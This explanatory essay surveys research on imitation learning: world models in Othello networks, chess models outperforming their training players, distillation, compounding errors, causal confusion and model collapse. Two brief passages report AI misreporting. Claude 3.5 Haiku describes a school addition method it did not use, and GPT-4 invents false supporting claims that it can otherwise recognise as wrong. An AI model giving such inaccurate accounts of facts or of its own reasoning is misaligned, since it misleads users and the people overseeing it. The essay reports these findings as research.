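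The count rules out a complete table but not a small table with some tricks added, which Block himself suggested. The tricks would be like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning key words into questions. The count also doesn't settle what else intelligence requires. Block thought that a computer that predicted everything you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not be intelligent either. This is much less obvious than the case of the table, because the computer would go through every step of your thinking as well as producing the result. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that even with the table, the machine's use of language reveals its lack of intelligence, not the process inside it.

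### The board inside an Othello network

It is hard to check whether a network has learned the causes of human writing, because there are so many. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on every change of colour so far.

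The researchers trained a small language model with eight layers on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Before training, its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time, and afterwards 0.01% of the time. A game can open on any of four squares, so to check that the network had not memorized games, they trained another copy without any game that began on one particular square, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

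The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board internally. As the network processes a game, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

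A probe might find information that the network never uses. So the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish calculating. It now predicted the legal moves for the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on that board. The method worked just as well for boards that no series of legal moves can produce, and that therefore could not have come from any stored game.

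*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. This let the researchers read the board with over 99% accuracy from weighted sums of the activations. They could also change the network's record of a disc's colour by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

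The network works out the board in a much messier way. A person would update the board after each move, but a network with eight layers cannot make up to sixty updates in a row. Researchers who traced its individual units in 2024 found many small rules tied to particular squares. For example, one unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers usually correct the error. The unit applies its rule only to these squares, although the rules of Othello are the same across the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but they thought a collection of small rules was more likely.

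Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before it finishes computing the state of the board. The network does represent the board, and changing that representation changes its predictions, but it also uses shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes such a case as a world model (an internal model of whatever produces the data) that only partly explains the network's behaviour.

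### Good predictions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network that is always exactly right about which tokens can come next has recovered the rules of the world that produced them, provided that world has a finite number of states. But a network that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of those rules. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board.

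They also trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One, trained on the shortest routes, found the shortest path between two new points 97% of the time. The researchers then sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 6%.

A network trained on random routes through the city handled detours much better, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions still contained impossible streets and flyovers. They found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. Expert players and efficient drivers encounter only a small part of the possible situations, so a network can predict what they do without learning much about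 the rest. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so variety may not be the whole explanation. But these results suggest that a language model benefits from text that is varied as well as plentiful.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. None was Newton's, and one gave the force as the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

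In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to the way the network was built. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. They instead gave their networks coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the training data to keep small errors from building up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done, while one given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces, as Newton had.

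Both networks predicted orbits well, so a low penalty did not determine which account of the planets a network would learn. The researchers tried a short window because they knew that under Newton's law the next position depends only on the last two. Someone looking for an unknown law would have less knowledge to guide that choice.

### Inside a commercial language model

Games and orbits are simple worlds, and these networks were trained on only one kind of data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They built a stand-in for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, traced which parts led to an answer, and checked the result by suppressing or replacing the corresponding activity in the original model.

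When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated a representation of Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with one for California, it answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorized the answer to the Dallas question, the answer would not have changed to Sacramento. The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, it activated "rabbit" as a possible last word, and when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a line that ended in "habit".

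To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out that it must end in 5. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had learned to add, as the penalty encourages it to, but it did not add the way people say they do. This is a small piece of evidence for Yudkowsky's guess that such models would not think like humans.

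The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Claude had also gone through post-training, so they could not attribute everything they found to imitation.

Language models show some of the same incoherence as the taxi network. In the 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people if the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The result may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

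Theory also suggests that capable systems have models of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned a model that predicts how its environment will change. Somebody who observes the agent's choices can extract this model. The theorem does not apply to every network with a low penalty. The taxi network was good at reaching its destination but failed when somebody interfered, so its competence was too narrow to require a good map.

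### What "stochastic parrot" got right

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has seen, according to how words tend to combine, but "without any reference to meaning". They argued that any meaning in the output comes from the reader.

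Bender and Alexander Koller had made the underlying argument a year earlier. They said that meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, so a system trained only on text cannot learn what the words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one of the islanders, she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

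A language model today can give sensible advice on fending off a bear with sticks because it has read a great deal about both. The octopus in "Climbing towards NLU" could not, because it had only two people's messages to learn from. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described a language model as stitching together sequences it had seen, and that description has not held up either. A network trained on Othello games could find the legal moves on a board that no game can reach, which it could not have done by stitching together sequences it had seen.

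The task developers trained a system to do does not settle how the system does it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who still dismiss AI as a parrot or as "just a next-token predictor". It argues that an AI predicts the next token in the same sense that a person predicts the next sensation. Not everybody will accept this account of the brain, but the response doesn't really depend on it.

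The claim about meaning is harder to test. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, or contact with the things words refer to, then no experiment on activations can show that a model trained on text has it. But that would follow from how "meaning" is defined, and would not limit what the model can do. The claim also applies less directly to the many current systems trained on images as well as text.

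The warning about readers has held up best. People are quick to attribute a mind to fluent text, and they did so long before language models. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so that she could talk privately with his psychiatrist program, which was about two hundred lines long.

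## Can an imitator outperform the people it copies?

Some chess programs trained only to copy weak players play considerably better than any of those players. This is surprising because a network learns to predict people's mistakes along with everything else they do, so a program that acts on its predictions should blunder about as often as the people did.

### Chess learned from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess server. Its records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and the models, with 50 million weights each, learned to predict the next character. They were never given the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings.

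A chess rating estimates a player's strength from past results. The average player is rated about 1500, and a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95% against them. The researchers trained three networks on games by players whose ratings were capped at 1000 for the first network, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. They rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, with ratings from about 1550 to 2140. A network that could not produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

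The outcome depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks moves from the network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the network predicts. At lower temperatures it favours the more likely moves, and close to 0 it almost always plays the most likely one. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, which made the network capped at 1000 about 500 points stronger than anyone it had copied. These two networks beat their caps only at low temperatures. The network capped at 1500 did not beat its cap and played about as well as the people in its data.

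The researchers call it "transcendence" when a model does better than everyone who produced its training data. They got the idea from an older program, Maia 1. Zhang and Malach (2024) write in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same work, that Maia 1 learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1200 but consistently plays at around 1500.

### What a lower temperature does

Suppose that in some position the players find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of three different blunders, each 20% of the time. A perfect imitator learns these probabilities. The usual way to apply a temperature T is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

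$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.25, each probability is raised to the power 4. The good move gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each blunder gets 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so the good move's share is 0.0256 / 0.0304. The program therefore plays the good move about 84% of the time, although nobody it copied managed more than 40%.

This works because people make different mistakes. If everyone instead makes the same blunder 60% of the time, the blunder's weight becomes 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, and the good move's probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.16. Lowering the temperature makes the most common move more likely, even when that move is a mistake.

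The same arithmetic shows why it helps to copy many people. Take two players who each find the good move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one overlooks an attack on the queen and the other overlooks an attack on a rook. A program that copied only one of them would play the good move 16% of the time at this low temperature, as with the shared blunder. A program that copied both would learn their average, 40% for the good move and 30% for each blunder, and at the same low temperature it would play the good move about 61% of the time.

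Zhang and Malach compare an imitator that outperforms the people it copies to a chess beginner who always plays the move that most of an auditorium of players rated 1000 shout out. Any one of those players will eventually overlook an attack on the queen, but most of them are unlikely to do so at the same time.

### The theorem and its condition

Zhang and colleagues proved that some such adjustment is necessary in their setting. They assume that k people answer the same questions equally often, and that the network has unlimited data and can fit it perfectly. Training then gives a network that reproduces the average of the people's probabilities. If R is the expected score, f_i is person i's way of answering and f̂ is the network's, then

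$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

At a temperature of 1, even a perfect imitator does no better on average than the best person it copied, because its expected performance is an average over all the people it copied.

They also proved that a low enough temperature makes the network outperform the best person if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would. This happens, for example, with a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random, or with people who each know one subject and guess at the rest. Suppose ten people answer a question with four options, and one knows the answer while the others guess. On average, the right answer gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the responses, and each wrong one gets 22.5%. The right answer is therefore the most likely, but it would not be if the other nine all believed the same wrong answer.

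### Why the strongest players were hardest to beat

The gain in chess came mainly from avoiding occasional blunders. In games between the network capped at 1000 and the lowest of the three Stockfish levels, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's chance of winning, as Stockfish estimates it, by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23%.

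To explain why the third network failed, the researchers measured how much players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a player rated 1500 who makes scattered mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 2000 may be stronger largely because they know things that nearly all players rated 1500 don't, and a vote among the weaker players can't supply that knowledge.

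Three sets of games are weak evidence for this, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The results could also have a more mundane explanation, since all three networks ended up near 1500, which may be as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board. Training a much larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

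Lower temperatures also improved the answers of several ordinary language models to questions about Wikipedia passages, so the effect is not limited to chess. But Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Three ways past the experts

A group can do better than its members in ways other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test them, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things connected by 54,500 facts, so that no existing language model could know any of it. Simulated experts, who each believed some of the facts and some falsehoods, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked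 them to complete statements such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

An imitator can outperform the experts it copies by averaging out their errors, as in the chess experiment. This is called denoising, and it requires the experts' errors to be unrelated. In another test, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong independently of one another. A model trained on their answers was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its most likely answer, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

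Selection works even if people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions about it, as long as the people who do know it write more of the text. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of questions on each subject, both get 60%. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model that copies them also gets 60%. But if each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% on each subject, without a lower temperature. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that everyone answers every question equally often.

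For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Here r is how well an expert does on question x, and g is the share of the text about x that the expert wrote. The condition requires that, on the whole, the better expert on a question writes more about it. The condition isn't sufficient, because if the lawyer were better at everything, adding the cryptographer's text could only make the model worse than the lawyer alone.

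In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the world. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew. People who write online keep less strictly to what they know. Much of what has been written about miracle diets, for example, comes from people who don't understand nutrition.

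Generalization means answering a question that none of the experts could. One question was which award the screenwriter of "Glyndor Aetheralis" received. For each test question, one expert knew the first fact needed and another knew the second. The training text included 80,000 two-step questions of this kind, but in each of them a single expert knew both facts. A model with a billion weights learned nearly all the individual facts, yet answered only 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that relied on simple associations between words. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

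The model did much better when it could name the screenwriter before giving the award, answering correctly over 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knew the fact needed for each step.

To generalize, a model needs training text with enough varied examples of facts being combined. The researchers explain this by comparing two ways a network could get the training questions right. It could memorize every two-step answer, or it could store the single facts and a procedure for joining them. The second is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the procedure. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the experiment probably met this condition, but the model still got most of the test questions wrong when it had to answer directly. Gradient descent is evidently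 only weakly biased toward the simpler solution, at least in a model of this size.

Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably means acquiring an ability that no source had and that combining the sources' knowledge would not provide. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have surpassed people, but by trial and error rather than imitation.

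A model could still become extremely useful by the three routes they do cover. No scientist has read more than a small fraction of the scientific literature, and some questions may have answers that follow from two papers nobody has read together. A model that could reliably combine such findings would produce results new to everybody. The experiment suggests that combining findings is the hardest of the three routes for a network, and that writing out the intermediate steps makes it much easier.

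### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, developers train a student model, usually a small one, to reproduce the output of a stronger teacher model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many developers trained freely available models on its answers, and several claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that most of this apparent success was a matter of style. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored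 31%, the results were:

| Student | Before training | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion weights | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained student used one too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. The students also became less toxic, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline offensive requests. Later work has found that students can also pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's text.

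About 6,000 examples aimed at one kind of question improved factual accuracy more than a far larger set of general conversations. Starting from a larger base model also helped more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, and that a little imitation afterwards mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

Since then, developers have turned to training models on a teacher's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. One student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a model of the same size instead, it solved 47%.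 R1 itself solved about 80%, so the student came close to its teacher but did not overtake it.

This result is much better than those of 2023 but doesn't contradict them. DeepSeek's student models started from stronger base models and were trained on the kind of problem they were tested on. Gudibande and colleagues had found that both help.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the standard procedure for distillation. The teacher writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each problem, the developers discard the traces whose answers are wrong, and the student learns to predict the remaining traces token by token. Developers rarely train on the teacher's probabilities, because companies often keep them private and different families of models divide text into different tokens.

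When developers discard a teacher's failed attempts, the student copies a better record than the teacher's own. Even if the teacher solves only 60% of the problems, every trace the student learns from ends in a correct answer, though some may reach it through bad reasoning and luck. In principle, this could let a student outperform its teacher, but the method requires problems with known answers. Developers can also apply it to a model's own output, which brings further difficulties.

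More detailed traces are not always better. *MI-Distillation* (2026) notes that a detailed trace may contain more information but be harder for a small student to learn. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a trace gives away the conclusion but leaves out the reasoning that supports it. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some correct traces help more than others, and that the teacher has to suit the student.

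Students may not need the teacher's real traces. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that students trained on artificial traces with an earlier method, Trace Inversion, did better than students trained on answers alone, and in some settings better than students trained on the original traces. The method was weaker on programming. If artificial traces can teach as well as real ones, the student is probably learning a usable way to solve the problem rather than the teacher's particular way of thinking.

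An imitator can also outperform its teacher by being faster. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, considers cases where the expert is a slow computer program. For instance, an exact program can take impractically long to find the shortest round trip through many cities. A network trained on that program's solutions for small maps can be used on far larger ones, although its routes may not be the shortest. The most capable model in the world has no stronger model to copy, so distillation by itself mostly spreads abilities that some other method had to produce first.

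## Where does learning by imitation break down?

Weak chess players blunder often, so the networks that copied them had the advantage of training on many examples of how people play on from bad positions. A good driver, by contrast, hardly ever lets the car drift toward a ditch, so a recording of good driving contains almost nothing about how to steer away from one.

### Small errors in long runs

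Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a program copies an expert and picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. The task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

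where J is the expected total cost, π̂ is the copy and π* is the expert. The T is squared because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may put it in situations it has never seen, where it gets every later step wrong as well.

Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step (ε = 0.01) on a task of 100 steps (T = 100). The chance of a run without any error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A copy that recovers immediately from each mistake will take one wrong step per run on average, while one that never recovers will take about 37. On a task of only 10 steps, the copy that never recovers would average about half a wrong step, so making the task ten times longer leads to about seventy times as many wrong steps.

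Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). They train a copy on the expert's runs and let it act. The expert then labels each situation the copy reached with the action the expert would have taken. They add these examples to the old ones, retrain on everything, and repeat. The extra cost is then at most roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the copies themselves reach, and u is the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right afterwards. If u is 3, the extra cost in the example above is at most about 3, instead of 100. But if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

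One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. More laps by the human expert did not help a program that only copied the expert, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the program that only copied its expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the program had never seen what to do when standing right next to one.

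The gain was much smaller in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A misread letter changes only a small part of what the program uses to read the next one.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the squared term can disappear without DAgger. The copy and the expert face the same situations until the copy first departs from what the expert would do. The chance of a departure during a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and training on recordings of the expert is enough to keep it low. If training uses the logarithmic penalty, as it does for language models, this chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of their length. The expected loss is at most this chance times the largest possible loss in a run. It therefore doesn't grow with the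 run's length, T, if the task has a single score of fixed size, and it grows only in proportion to T if every step is scored.

The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the network uses the same weights at every step and could reproduce the expert exactly. Language models use the same weights at every step, but writers don't always choose the same next word after the same text. Foster and colleagues proved that when an expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, even if the learner can question the expert during training.

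In their experiments, the expert was a network, and they copied it with a network of the same design. The copies did no worse on longer runs in a walking task and an Atari game. In a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, they did worse as the strings got longer, apparently because longer strings required a more complex expert. Writing is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a book takes skills that a paragraph doesn't.

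Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models could not become reliable. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer for good, a 1,000-token answer will be right about once in 23,000 attempts. But language models write working programs of that length, so fatal errors must be far rarer. Most tokens have acceptable alternatives, and a model can sometimes correct a mistake it has already written.

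### The brake light

A copy can also predict the expert very well for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light. When the network drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only after it brakes. If somebody covers the dashboard, the network has to learn to watch for pedestrians instead.

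The driver's previous action can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds. A network that repeats the last action will be right 98% of the time, but wrong whenever the driver starts or stops braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as a widespread form of the confusion.

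De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which two identically designed networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One also received the car's recent path. It predicted the recorded driving better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the other's distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. De Haan and colleagues found the same thing in the game Pong when they printed the previous action in a corner of the screen. This is a problem for judging an imitator by how well it predicts recordings it hasn't seen, which is what the scaling curves for language models measure.

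The recordings usually can't show whether the driver was responding to the light or the pedestrian, because the light and the braking always occur together. An experiment can, for example if somebody switches the light on by hand and the driver doesn't brake. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs. They then either let versions using different inputs act and compared their scores, or asked the expert about the situations where the versions disagreed most. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

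Other researchers have looked for evidence that is easier to collect. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies a task's starting state to find which inputs can safely be hidden from the imitator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking, which are a good clue to what the demonstrator was responding to.

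Asking people which of two results they prefer, instead of copying what they do, doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which systems learned a reward from such preferences. The systems relied on the wrong features even when they had many comparisons.

### What the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the recording leaves out the real cause of the expert's actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Every opened box in these records holds a prize, so when the program has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts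 a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

The same mistake can keep a program from learning from experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best machine, a the machine somebody plays and o the outcome. A program that watches the expert should update its probabilities by

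$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

because the expert's choice is evidence of what the expert knows. When the program itself makes the choice, it should leave out the middle factor:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Suppose the program starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best, then plays machine 3 at random and wins nothing. The correct formula lowers machine 3's probability to about 8%. If the program treats its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 33%, even though it lost. Ortega and colleagues report three runs of a program that makes this mistake. It settled on a wrong machine in two of them, and in one of those it played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20. In all three runs with the correct formula, the program ended up playing mostly the best machine.

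Written text leaves out much of what its authors knew. A biographer who writes that a chemist was born in 1871 has looked it up, but the sentence doesn't show that. A base model learns from many such sentences that a definite year follows "was born in". If it has read almost nothing about a particular chemist, it will spread its probability over many years, and the program that generates the text will draw one of them, say 1868. That year is now part of the text, and in the writing the model learned from, authors had usually checked the years they gave. So the model may go on to say she was 22 when she graduated in 1890.

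Muru Zhang and colleagues observed something like this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then make a false claim to support it, such as an incorrect factorization of a number. When the researchers asked about these claims separately, GPT-4 recognized 87% of them as wrong, so it had evidently made them to fit its first answer.

The theory is better at explaining why one invented fact leads to others than why a model invents the first one. The first requires only that the model has learned to write confidently about things it doesn't know. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text contains plenty of clues to what its author knew, and large when the text is ambiguous. They point out that neither more data nor a larger network removes the bias.

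In their remedy, which resembles DAgger, the program makes its own choices during training, and an expert who has the hidden information shows what the right choice would have been. For facts, a simpler remedy is to let the system look up the year before it writes the sentence, so that it has the information the biographer had. Developers also use reinforcement learning to penalize wrong answers, which goes beyond imitation.

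### Copies of copies

Much of the new text on the web now comes from language models, so developers who collect web text will train new models partly on the output of old ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that training on such text indiscriminately causes irreversible defects, in which rare content disappears. They named this model collapse.

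Rare content disappears because each generation of models learns from a finite sample. Suppose one in 10,000 sentences generated by a model mentions a certain rare disease. If the next model learns from 10,000 of those sentences, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. Later models trained only on their predecessors' output then have no way to learn about it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such experiments had discarded the old data in each generation, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, the error on real stories kept rising, and by the tenth generation a model wrote sentences such as "It was other." When the researchers instead trained each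 model on the original stories and all the later ones, the error stayed level or fell.

They proved a similar result for a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is c, the error after n generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nc, \qquad E_{\text{keep}} = c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,c$$

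After ten generations, the error is 10c if each new batch of data replaces the last and about 1.55c if the researchers keep everything. The tenth batch is a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise adds a hundredth as much to the squared error as it would if it replaced the rest. Using more data doesn't have the same effect if all of it is synthetic. When the researchers gave each language model as much text as in the accumulating case, but all of it from the previous model, performance still got worse, though more slowly.

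Lowering the temperature to 0.3 made the error rise faster when the researchers replaced the data. A low temperature suppressed unusual mistakes in the chess networks, but it also suppresses unusual outputs that are correct.

Keeping the data didn't solve the problem completely. In networks that generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. The language models were tiny, and the "real" stories they started from were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* claims that collapse persists in large models and that even a very small share of synthetic text can cause it. The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that keeps growing, so by their definition a model whose error levels off at 1.6 times the original has not collapsed,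 although it is plainly worse.

In another simplified model, copying from copies is even useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured language, although its networks are far simpler than language models.

Developers are selective about the synthetic text they use. The leading American companies publish little about their training data, but Microsoft described the data for its model Phi-4 in December 2024. About 40% of the training mixture was synthetic and another 15% was rewritten web pages. Much of the synthetic text came from GPT-4o, and Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. As in distillation, developers can discard generated examples that fail a check. The check adds information that the generating model did not supply,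 which is why carefully chosen synthetic data can improve a model while plain copies make it worse.

### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. They project that, if trends continue, developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. This will happen sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a fairly small model on much more text than would make the best use of the computing power, so that the model is cheaper to run.

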